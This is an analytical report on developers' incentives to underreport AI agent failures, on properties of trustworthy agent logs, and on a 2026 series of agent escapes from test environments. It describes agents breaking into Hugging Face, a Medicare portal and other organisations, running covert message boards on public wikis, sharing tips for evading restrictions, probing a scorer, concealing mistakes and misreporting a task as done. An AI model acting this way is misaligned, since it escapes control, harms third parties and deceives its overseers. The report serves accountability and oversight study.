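# Why developers underreport AI agent errors, and how agent logs could be made trustworthy

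## Agent errors, the records they leave, and when silence pays

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or calling online services, with little step-by-step human direction. People use agents to write software, produce research reports and buy things online. Their mistakes can affect real files and machines. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes among recent harms a case in which an AI system deleted all of a company's code.

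When an AI agent makes a mistake, the fullest account is usually its log, the stored record of what it did. The company that built or runs the agent usually holds that log. It often decides whether anyone else learns of the mistake, and disclosure often harms it. Proposals for addressing this conflict of interest include confidential reporting channels, logs that reveal tampering, secure hardware and outside auditors. Whether each works depends on what a buyer or regulator could check without trusting the developer.

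### What the log holds, and who has it

Suppose a software vendor sells a retailer an agent that runs on another company's model. The retailer asks the agent to delete old test data. The agent connects to the retailer's database, which a cloud company hosts, mistakes the live customer table for a test copy and sends a command to delete it. The database rejects the command because an engineer had switched on deletion protection. The agent then tells the retailer that the clean-up is done.

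*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an agent's activity log as a record of all its inputs and outputs, kept separately for each component. The model's log contains its prompts, outside material such as web pages, its written reasoning, and its actions and replies. The log for the scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes text between model, user and tools) contains tool calls, their results, and the output of any safety filters. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds permission checks, use of credentials and changes to the agent's memory, but no single party has all of these records.

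| Record | Who usually holds it | What it would show about the retailer's database |
|---|---|---|
| Model's written reasoning | Model developer, sometimes the vendor | Why the agent took the live table for a test copy |
| Prompts, tool calls, scaffolding logs | Vendor (the deployer) | The delete command and the refusal |
| Approvals and permissions | Vendor, or the server that issues permissions | Whether a person agreed, and what the agent could touch |
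| Requests that reached the tool | Cloud company (the tool provider) | The same command, recorded by someone else |
| Effects in the world | Retailer and its shoppers | Nothing, because the command failed |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly divides the work between agent developers, who should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and deployers, who should configure and protect those logs. But current records often lack retries, approvals and handovers between agents, according to Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) in *Auditable Agents*.

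Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks. A report should contain the relevant parts of the log with personal data removed, the exact model and system version, runtime settings, and a description of the tools the agent could use. The company should also keep complete inputs and outputs for every component, with timestamps and anonymised user identifiers; a history of changes to the system; and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. An investigator needs these records to distinguish causes in how the company built the system, in the task and surroundings (such as a malicious web page), and in how the agent handled the task (such as overlooking an input).

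One example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Public advisories described the attack but left out the intermediate prompts, outputs and reasoning, so outsiders could not work out why the agent complied or judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

Even the holder of a record may not keep it for long. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. Customers have good privacy reasons to want this, but it also means there may be no log of a failure discovered six weeks later.

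### Flaws, near misses and incidents

The vendor's agent had a flaw before anything happened, because its credentials let it delete live tables when the job called only for deleting test ones. The refused command was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not because of a safeguard or luck. Without deletion protection, the same command would have been an incident, an event in which an agent's action causes harm or unauthorised access. Wei and Heim also count near misses as incidents, while the OECD uses "incident" only for events that lead to harm.

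Most of the information is in near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody knows whether the ratio is similar for agents, but if it is, a public record of only harmful events leaves out most of the warnings. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties points out that existing catalogues of AI incidents have this defect because they draw on media reports, which don't cover failed commands.

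### Four properties of a trustworthy log

Suppose the retailer hears a rumour and asks for the log. It might first want integrity, meaning that no one has changed an entry since the agent's software wrote it. Nian and colleagues grade integrity on four levels, from weakest to strongest: no protection, append-only storage, entries linked by hashes (short fingerprints that change if the data change), and digital signatures. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered a tamper-evident or cryptographically protected record. Most agents keep a simple text log that a malicious add-on can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*.

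Integrity protects only the events that reached the log. If the vendor's software records successful commands and drops failed ones, every fingerprint will match even though the delete command is absent. That log lacks completeness, which requires a log to contain every event that belongs in it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that financial auditors have long tested separately whether the recorded events happened and whether the books contain every event.

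A log can also be wrong even if it is unaltered and has no gaps. The agent told the retailer that the clean-up was done. If the vendor's log stores that message as the outcome of the task, the entry fails the test of faithfulness because it does not match what the agent did. Written reasoning can also be unfaithful, since a model's stated reasons do not always match the process that produced its action. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this limit but still recommend keeping the reasoning.

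The fourth property, independence, means that someone other than the developer can check the log without the developer's permission. In an invented case from Zhao, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window and the mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. If that server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim. To confirm the claim, an auditor would have to know that the records covered every email in the period. Having different departments write the records makes a lie harder to keep consistent, but all three departments belong to the same firm, and a customer or other outsider could see the records only if the firm agreed.

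Even a log with all four properties may have too little detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues give the example of a database call logged accurately but without its arguments, so nobody can tell what the agent asked for. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however much else is logged.

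### The reporting sum

A developer that discovers a failure, as AI companies did in 2026 when their agents escaped from test environments, can report it or keep quiet. Call the cost of reporting *R*: legal exposure, lost sales, staff time. Call the cost of being found out later *E*. Let *q* be the discovery chance, the probability that outsiders learn of a failure the developer has not reported. A developer that looks only at its own costs gains by reporting if

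*R* < *q* × *E*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer loses 10 units by reporting an agent's error and 50 if they stay silent and the error is discovered. If the chance of discovery is 0.1, silence loses them 5 units on average, so they do better by not reporting. The expected losses are equal when the chance is 0.2 (10 divided by 50), and above that the developer loses less by reporting.

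| Change (all figures illustrative) | *R* | *E* | Silence pays while *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Immunity for those who report | 4 | 50 | 0.08 |
| Heavier penalty for concealment | 10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Better outside detection | 10 | 50 | 0.20, but *q* itself rises |

Most of the remedies in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) fit one of these rows. Legal safe harbours and anonymised reports lower *R*. The paper's proposal to share safety information only with developers who contribute it also lowers *R* in effect, because it attaches a benefit to reporting. Sanctions for misreporting raise *E*, and independent auditors raise *q*. These remedies can work against each other. Wei and Heim observe that people stop reporting to a voluntary system if the agency that receives the reports may fine them,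 which is why few systems succeed at both spreading lessons and imposing penalties.

This calculation assumes that reporting ends the matter, which is often untrue. If a report gives a plaintiff evidence for a lawsuit, the cost of reporting, *R*, rises towards the cost of exposure, *E*. If *R* is 45 and *E* is 50, silence has the lower expected cost as long as the chance of discovery is below 0.9.

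Developers have even less reason to report near misses, because no victim complains and *q*, the chance of discovery, may be tiny. If *q* is 0.01 and reporting means a loss of 10, the loss from exposure would have to exceed 1,000 before reporting became the better choice. Penalties that large are hard to imagine for an event that hurt nobody, so the remaining options are to reduce the loss from reporting to almost nothing or to give outsiders some way to see the event.

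### Why silence does not count as a confession

Some economists argue that silence should not pay. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. They can also count the apples after the sale, so the seller can be vague but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller discloses the true number.

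Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a general version, in which a salesman may conceal data but not misstate them. He can always reveal everything, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves buyers with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full facts would. Buyers' estimates therefore never fall below what the facts support. But buyers understand his strategy, so their estimates must also be right on average. Since they are never too low, they cannot be too high either, and he gains nothing by being vague.

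Buyers need not treat an agent vendor with no published failures as the worst on the market, although the theorem implies they should. Milgrom himself identified the weak point, which is the proof's assumption that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," or, for a log, that the log is complete.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information whose release would do their firms' future earnings no harm. One answer turns on whether they have any. Some sellers have nothing to report and cannot prove it, so a seller with bad news can hide among them. The arithmetic appears in a later draft, Dye (2015), *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*. If a seller has news with probability *p*, and a share *G* of possible news is bad enough to hide, the chance that a silent seller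 has nothing to report is

(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *pG*).

If *p* is 0.5 and *G* is 0.2, again for illustration, 83% of silent sellers are not concealing anything, so buyers who treated every silent seller as a concealer would usually be wrong. If *p* rises to 0.99 and *G* stays the same, that share falls below 5%, and silence is again strong evidence of concealment, as Grossman's argument requires.

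Near misses fall under Dye's exception because a vendor whose agent has never tried to delete a live table looks the same from outside as one whose agent tried last Tuesday. The theory also suggests a remedy short of publishing the log. Dye shows in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A bare notice from the retailer's database host that it had refused a deletion attempted with the agent's credentials would give the retailer much of that knowledge, and the vendor could no longer pass as having nothing to report.

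Penalties are less dependable than the reporting sum implies. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) finds that higher damages, or a higher chance of being caught, can make a seller disclose less often. In its model, buyers receive the damages if concealment is discovered, so they will pay more for a silent seller's goods, and the higher price makes silence more attractive. A fixed fine paid to a regulator should avoid this effect because it would not compensate buyers. The result is also open to dispute. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) describes a form of settlement under which greater liability does encourage disclosure.

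Three pressures therefore affect a developer's decision to report a failure. The first two, liability and lost sales, raise the cost of reporting. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability already discourages companies from documenting incidents fully, and lost sales are greater when rivals stay silent. The third is the developer's control of its own log. A company that alone decides what to record, how long to keep it and who may read it can strongly influence *q*, its chance of being discovered.

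## How AI companies disclosed their agents' escapes from test environments in 2026

In 2026, agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into other organisations' computer systems without the companies intending it. Most of the agents were taking tests of hacking skill in environments that should have had no route to the internet, and some of OpenAI's were doing research tasks for which they could read the web but not post to it. The accidents were very alike, and one contractor, Irregular, ran tests for all four companies, so the differences in when and how the public heard about the accidents come mostly from decisions people made afterwards.

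### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13 while working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI later published a technical report in which it dated the events and was fairly frank about how much staff had seen beforehand.

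Around May 26, an internal OpenAI team first noticed an agent using Artifactory, a store of software packages that the company ran on its own machines, as a message board for other agents. The team also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw the message board too, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' activity brought Artifactory down. The next day responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it over July 5 and 6 with tighter restrictions. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents were on the internet again.

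Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, was the first public account. It described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and mentioned a report to law enforcement, but the company did not yet know whose model was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and that it had found an OpenAI hostname in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

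One of the earlier events was a near miss. On May 8 an agent attacked Artifactory to try to reach the internet, but the attack failed. The takeover that responders found on July 5 was an incident for OpenAI, because agents had gained unauthorised control of one of its systems. It was closer to a near miss for outsiders, since it showed that agents would break into infrastructure to solve a test, but OpenAI reports no harm to third parties.

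On May 26, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed on the public web and used them to create a repository and a small relay application on Hugging Face's platform. This was unauthorised access to other people's accounts, and it happened more than six weeks before the incident that Hugging Face noticed. OpenAI doesn't make clear in its report whether the team that spotted odd behaviour around that date knew about the tokens. It found no evidence connecting this activity with the July break-in.

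JFrog, which makes Artifactory, is the only outsider the report names as hearing anything before July 17. OpenAI sent it details of a software vulnerability on July 6, as is normal when someone finds a flaw in another company's product. A warning to Hugging Face might also have helped. On July 10 an agent found 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset, and agents used exposed credentials like these in the attack. If Hugging Face had known in June that OpenAI's agents were collecting such credentials, it could have searched for them and cancelled them, though the agents could still have exploited flaws in its software.

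OpenAI disclosed the incident one day after making the connection, but this is weak evidence of its general willingness to report. By then Hugging Face had the hostname and a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, and it was in contact with the police. The chance of discovery, *q*, was close to 1, so even a company that cared only about its own interests would have disclosed the incident.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check the earlier part of the chain in the same way. Hugging Face's log covers what happened on its own systems, and only OpenAI has a record of the June 27 advice. The outside researchers OpenAI invited looked mostly at the events of July 7 to 13. Redwood Research, which supplied one of them, states that the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. But the chain embarrasses the company that published it, which is some reason to believe it.

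### Anthropic's review and Irregular's other customers

Anthropic's case is a better test of willingness to disclose, because the affected organisations it had reached before publishing had not detected the activity. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its old test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By July 24 it had identified three incidents in 141,006 runs. On July 27 it notified Irregular, whose test environment the agents had been using, and the three affected organisations. When it published on July 30, it had reached only two of the three.

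Anthropic published quickly, six days after discovering the incidents, but it was slow to discover them. The earliest dated from April, and the evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts since then. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped expose the problem sooner. For about three months nobody had looked for the incidents, so nobody was deciding whether to disclose them.

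Anthropic also published at a time when disclosure would do it unusually little harm. OpenAI had just admitted to something more alarming, and Anthropic's post lists how its own case differed: its models had used an open internet connection, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw, and its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real. In the reporting sum, OpenAI's admission had lowered *R*, the loss from reporting, for whichever company came second. *q* had probably risen too, because Irregular worked for several of Anthropic's rivals and would have to tell them about the same fault. The disclosure is still just as useful, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if it had found the transcripts in May, with no other company in the news.

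By August 5, OpenAI had also disclosed an accident involving its own models in an Irregular test. Two more Irregular customers said nothing until journalists found out. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to an Irregular spokesperson, the labs concerned had known since late July. Meta confirmed its case on August 5 or 6 (news outlets disagree on the day), after the technology publication The Information obtained the story. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and a spokesperson promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Meta had launched an AI coding agent that same week.

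Google waited until September 18, when the Wall Street Journal had the story, to disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in a public repository in the other two. In a Journal passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, Google explained that it did not think the break-ins warranted public disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

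That reason has some merit, since a model that stops is less worrying than one that carries on, and Google did contact the companies affected. But an agent that guesses passwords until it gets in has gained unauthorised access, even if it then leaves. Anthropic had faced nearly the same question in July. In the third of its incidents, a research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the target was real and stopped, and Anthropic published it alongside the other two. So Google chose its threshold, and nobody outside the company could review that choice until the Journal's reporters got involved. The transcripts are also the only way to confirm that the model really stopped at once.

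Irregular knew more than any single lab because the same fault had affected several customers. But it could not easily speak publicly, since those customers pay it and expect confidentiality. In its first public statement, Irregular stressed that what happened was not a "sandbox escape" and that no issues remained open, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In a longer account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which was online by mid-August, the company wrote that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers," without naming them. A reader in August would reasonably have concluded that every lab involved had come forward, but Google did not comment until about a month later.

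The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models but does not sell them. Between July 25 and July 28, agents in its own tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute described the attempts as unsuccessful and knew of no resulting harm, which is close to the position Google took about Gemini. It had still published an incident report by August 5, with 19 cases from 122 test attempts. One example is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that commercial costs affect companies' decisions about disclosure.

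### The German wiki and the Australian health portal

DseWiki is a little-used German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents started posting there on May 24, a moderator began cleaning up on June 2, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week starting June 16. They stopped on June 22, except for a final burst of activity at the start of July. The agents were swapping answers to timed research questions, as well as tips for getting around their restrictions.

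The moderator could see all of these edits but had no obvious way to prove whose agents were making them. In late August, researchers from the Nightingale Collective, who had been looking for stray agents since the Hugging Face break-in, supplied evidence pointing to OpenAI. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher." Anyone can choose such a name, but server logs also pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and recorded repeated visits by OpenAI employees.

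Reuters published the findings on September 4 in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity but had met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers.

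An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." The denial does not address the allegations that other people resisted a wider inquiry or that officials knew and kept quiet. The spokesperson added that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. OpenAI had asked to see the researchers' findings before publication, but Reuters and the researchers declined.

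It is unclear when OpenAI first learned of its agents' activity on the wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses with ties to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If they were right, someone at OpenAI knew in June. But Seetharaman and Satter describe employees visiting after the episode, which would also fit a discovery in August. When OpenAI confirmed the activity on X, it did not say when it had learned of it.

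Investigators soon found more sites. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed findings on September 9 that six groups of investigators had shared or posted. One researcher had counted 18 new sites, and the Nightingale group had counted 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that there were more than ten. Fortune (2026) noted that some of the activity fell outside the period the first report covered. The man who hosts DseWiki and five of the other wikis said that OpenAI had not contacted him. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) credits volunteers with these finds. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own records and found OpenAI agents there too.

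OpenAI told Reuters that it was conducting a broader review and had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face." By then its security team had documented a breach of an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released on November 23.

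On June 19, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at 2.42 am on September 10, Australian time. In San Francisco it was still September 9, the date of the Reuters article that included OpenAI's statement. The statement may well have been accurate, since OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, but readers could not tell from it that an agent had broken into a government server.

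OpenAI sent the email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability." Agency staff first saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after the email. The government also lost time, but OpenAI had known about the breach for about four weeks before it sent the email, and by then the breach was twelve weeks old. The prime minister's complaint was about OpenAI's delay, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of the Australian parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The company admitted that its initial responses "fell short," in the words of Information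 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

| Event (2026 unless stated) | When the developer knew | First public word | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | July 20, with warning signs from May 26 | July 16 | Hugging Face, the victim |
| Anthropic agents access three organisations, from April | July 23–24 | July 30 | Anthropic |
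| OpenAI model attacks a real website in an Irregular test | Late July, by Irregular's account | By August 5 | OpenAI |
| Meta model hacks a company in an Irregular test | Late July, by Irregular's account | August 5 or 6 | The Information |
| OpenAI agents take over DseWiki, from May | Weeks before September 4, possibly June | September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Six cases of misbehaviour at OpenAI, from October 2025 | Not stated | September 16 | OpenAI |
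| Google model breaks into three companies, May | Late July, by Irregular's account | September 18 | Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal, June 19 | By August 12 | By September 24 | OpenAI told the agency privately on September 10 |

In three of these eight cases, the developer was the first to disclose the escape publicly. That fraction can't be used to estimate how often AI companies report escapes, because the table is missing any case that a company has kept secret.

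### Why some companies kept quiet

The companies' most sympathetic explanation is that they did not understand what they were seeing, and the evidence supports this for the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance in early July, although lower-level responders had seen it on June 27. If those leaders had understood the danger and wanted to hide it, they would probably not have restarted the tests on July 7. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also believes that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

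The same explanation is much weaker after July 21. In early August OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, about how agents had used an improvised message board to plan an attack. Officials who learned around then that other agents had been running a message board on someone else's website had good reason to see why it mattered. OpenAI answered that the wiki resembled kinds of misalignment it had already disclosed. That's a fair point about the behaviour, but a wiki owner with thousands of unwanted edits to delete needs to know whose agents made them. Checking billions of runs takes time, which may explain part of the Medicare delay, but not the four weeks that passed after the security team had written the breach down.

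Fear of lawsuits fits some cases and not others. Anonymous sources alleged that legal advisers resisted a wider inquiry, which would support this explanation, but OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged investigation. If liability were the main concern, companies would presumably be slowest to disclose incidents with identifiable victims and damage. Google and the Medicare case match that pattern. Anthropic doesn't, because it published within a week even though, in its most serious incident, agents had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. The wiki case doesn't match either, because OpenAI kept quiet about activity that Satter and Seetharaman considered closer to spam than to hacking.

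Reputation explains the wiki case better. OpenAI was still dealing with one scandal, and it unveiled a new model, Astra, in the week that Reuters broke the story. Buyers were also paying attention, and an industry analyst told Osmonbekov that security was "moving up in terms of tech partner selection criteria" after these events. Meta launched a coding agent in the week of its own confirmation, which gave it an obvious commercial reason to prefer silence, although nothing public shows that the launch affected what Meta said or when.

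Willison objects that a cover-up of the wiki would have made no sense, because the evidence was on dozens of public websites. One reply is that it had been there since May and no outsider had traced it to OpenAI. The company may have thought the chance of discovery, *q*, was small. The Hugging Face disclosure then prompted researchers to look for other stray agents, so admitting one failure made the discovery of the next more likely. A company in that position would do better to search its own records and disclose everything it finds at once. OpenAI did search, but it released its findings a few at a time, and outsiders found several before OpenAI disclosed them.

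OpenAI's explanation is that nobody had told companies what to report. In a statement on X, quoted by Gizmodo, it wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. According to Nolan, no US law required disclosure of the wiki activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had signed a European code with reporting deadlines, but says that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. The European Commission received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when.

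The lack of a standard let companies stay silent without breaking a rule, but it does not explain why they chose to, since Anthropic published under the same US rules. It is an even weaker excuse for not answering a direct question. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer.

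OpenAI published its own voluntary standard on September 16, along with six previously undisclosed cases. They included models that tried to conceal mistakes during training and models that uploaded files to public websites without asking. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) does not list the Medicare breach among the six, although OpenAI had told the Australian agency about it a week earlier. There is a good reason to leave it out, since publishing a flaw in someone else's server before they have fixed it invites further attacks.

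Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case for review by OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. OpenAI has committed to publishing a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer, and Fried and Sabin mention no time limit for them. The Hugging Face, DseWiki and Medicare portal cases all involved third parties. Employees who think reviewers have wrongly withheld a case can appeal to senior leadership, so appeals also stay inside OpenAI. To check whether OpenAI met its six-day deadline, an outsider would need to know when an employee flagged the case and how reviewers classified it, and both facts are in OpenAI's own records.

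## What outsiders could learn from the companies' logs

The best evidence about the summer's break-ins was in Hugging Face's own records and in the transcripts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Hugging Face, as the victim, could read its records without anyone's permission, but OpenAI and Anthropic could choose who else saw the transcripts.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

After its first disclosure, Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary at length. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs on a rented sandbox for running code, which belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had taken over the sandbox and used it as their base. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the logs that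 the agents had left there. They matched these with records from Hugging Face's own platform and used AI models that anyone can download to decode most of the commands the agents had scrambled.

This was enough to work out how the agents got in, how they moved between systems and what they took. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, and the only customer records they read were operational data about search queries. Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's transcripts, but it was lucky, because if the agents had attacked directly from OpenAI's machines, there would have been no outside sandbox to recover logs from.

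The reconstruction was weaker on who had taken part and why. Hugging Face described a single agent, which it believed was trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had access to OpenAI's transcripts, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face was partly right about the motive, since many of the agents were also looking for solutions. But a regulator judging OpenAI's fix would want to know that hundreds of agents had cooperated, and OpenAI held most of the evidence for that.

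Hugging Face's customers have to trust the company, which also has a reputation to protect. *further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports that people had already told Hugging Face about similar vulnerabilities through its bug bounty programme, and that it had only partly fixed them. The post also identifies changes to a public repository that its authors believe the agents made with a stolen token. Anyone could inspect those changes, but linking them to the agents requires some inference.

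The two companies' records support each other on when the agents lost access. Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on July 13, and Wijk and colleagues found the same date in OpenAI's transcripts.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the material. Few outsiders could afford an investigation like this unless the company subsidised it.

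OpenAI set the dates to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to answer. Most were about what the agents had done, how they had reasoned, and whether they had cooperated or hidden their actions. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI used their findings in its technical report, but the investigators did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

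An OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal a week before the period under study began, and OpenAI had documented this by the investigators' last visit. Because of the limits on its scope, the investigators' report could be accurate on everything it covered and still leave readers unaware of the breach.

Wijk and colleagues learned a little from interviews about what happened outside those dates. They talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and several people told them that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigators put this in a footnote, nine days before Reuters reported on the German wiki.

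They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, although it had agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and general terms of their work. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so they paraphrased some of the rest. Readers can therefore check less of the evidence. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

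### Looking for missing transcripts

OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and later about 200 more, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators also had a copy of the message board the agents had used, with more than 70,000 messages and files, so they could test whether they had all the relevant transcripts. If they did, they should be able to pick a message from the board and find the agent that wrote it.

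They sampled 100 messages, 15 of which were about the Hugging Face attack, and at first could identify the writers of only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simpler, broader search for any test run in the period that mentioned the board, and supplied about 1,200 transcripts. Some were already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300.

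When the investigators repeated the test, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more, leaving one unexplained. If 5% of messages had come from agents missing from the collection, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 4% chance of including one or none of them. The result supports the investigators' estimate that well over 95% of the agents' activity on the board came from agents whose transcripts they had. Because some transcripts had gaps or stopped early, the investigators estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of the activity.

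This is a good test because agents wrote to the board and a separate system recorded the transcripts, so comparing the two revealed gaps in either one. But OpenAI supplied both records. The test also shows little about communication outside the board. The investigators knew that agents had exchanged some files through outside services, and judged from the transcripts that this was a small minority of the traffic.

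Anthropic's July search for incidents was incomplete in a way that no test of this kind would have caught. It found three incidents, but covered only the runs in which the company believed its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, added a fourth. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems during a test, after failing to abort its task. The July search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR.

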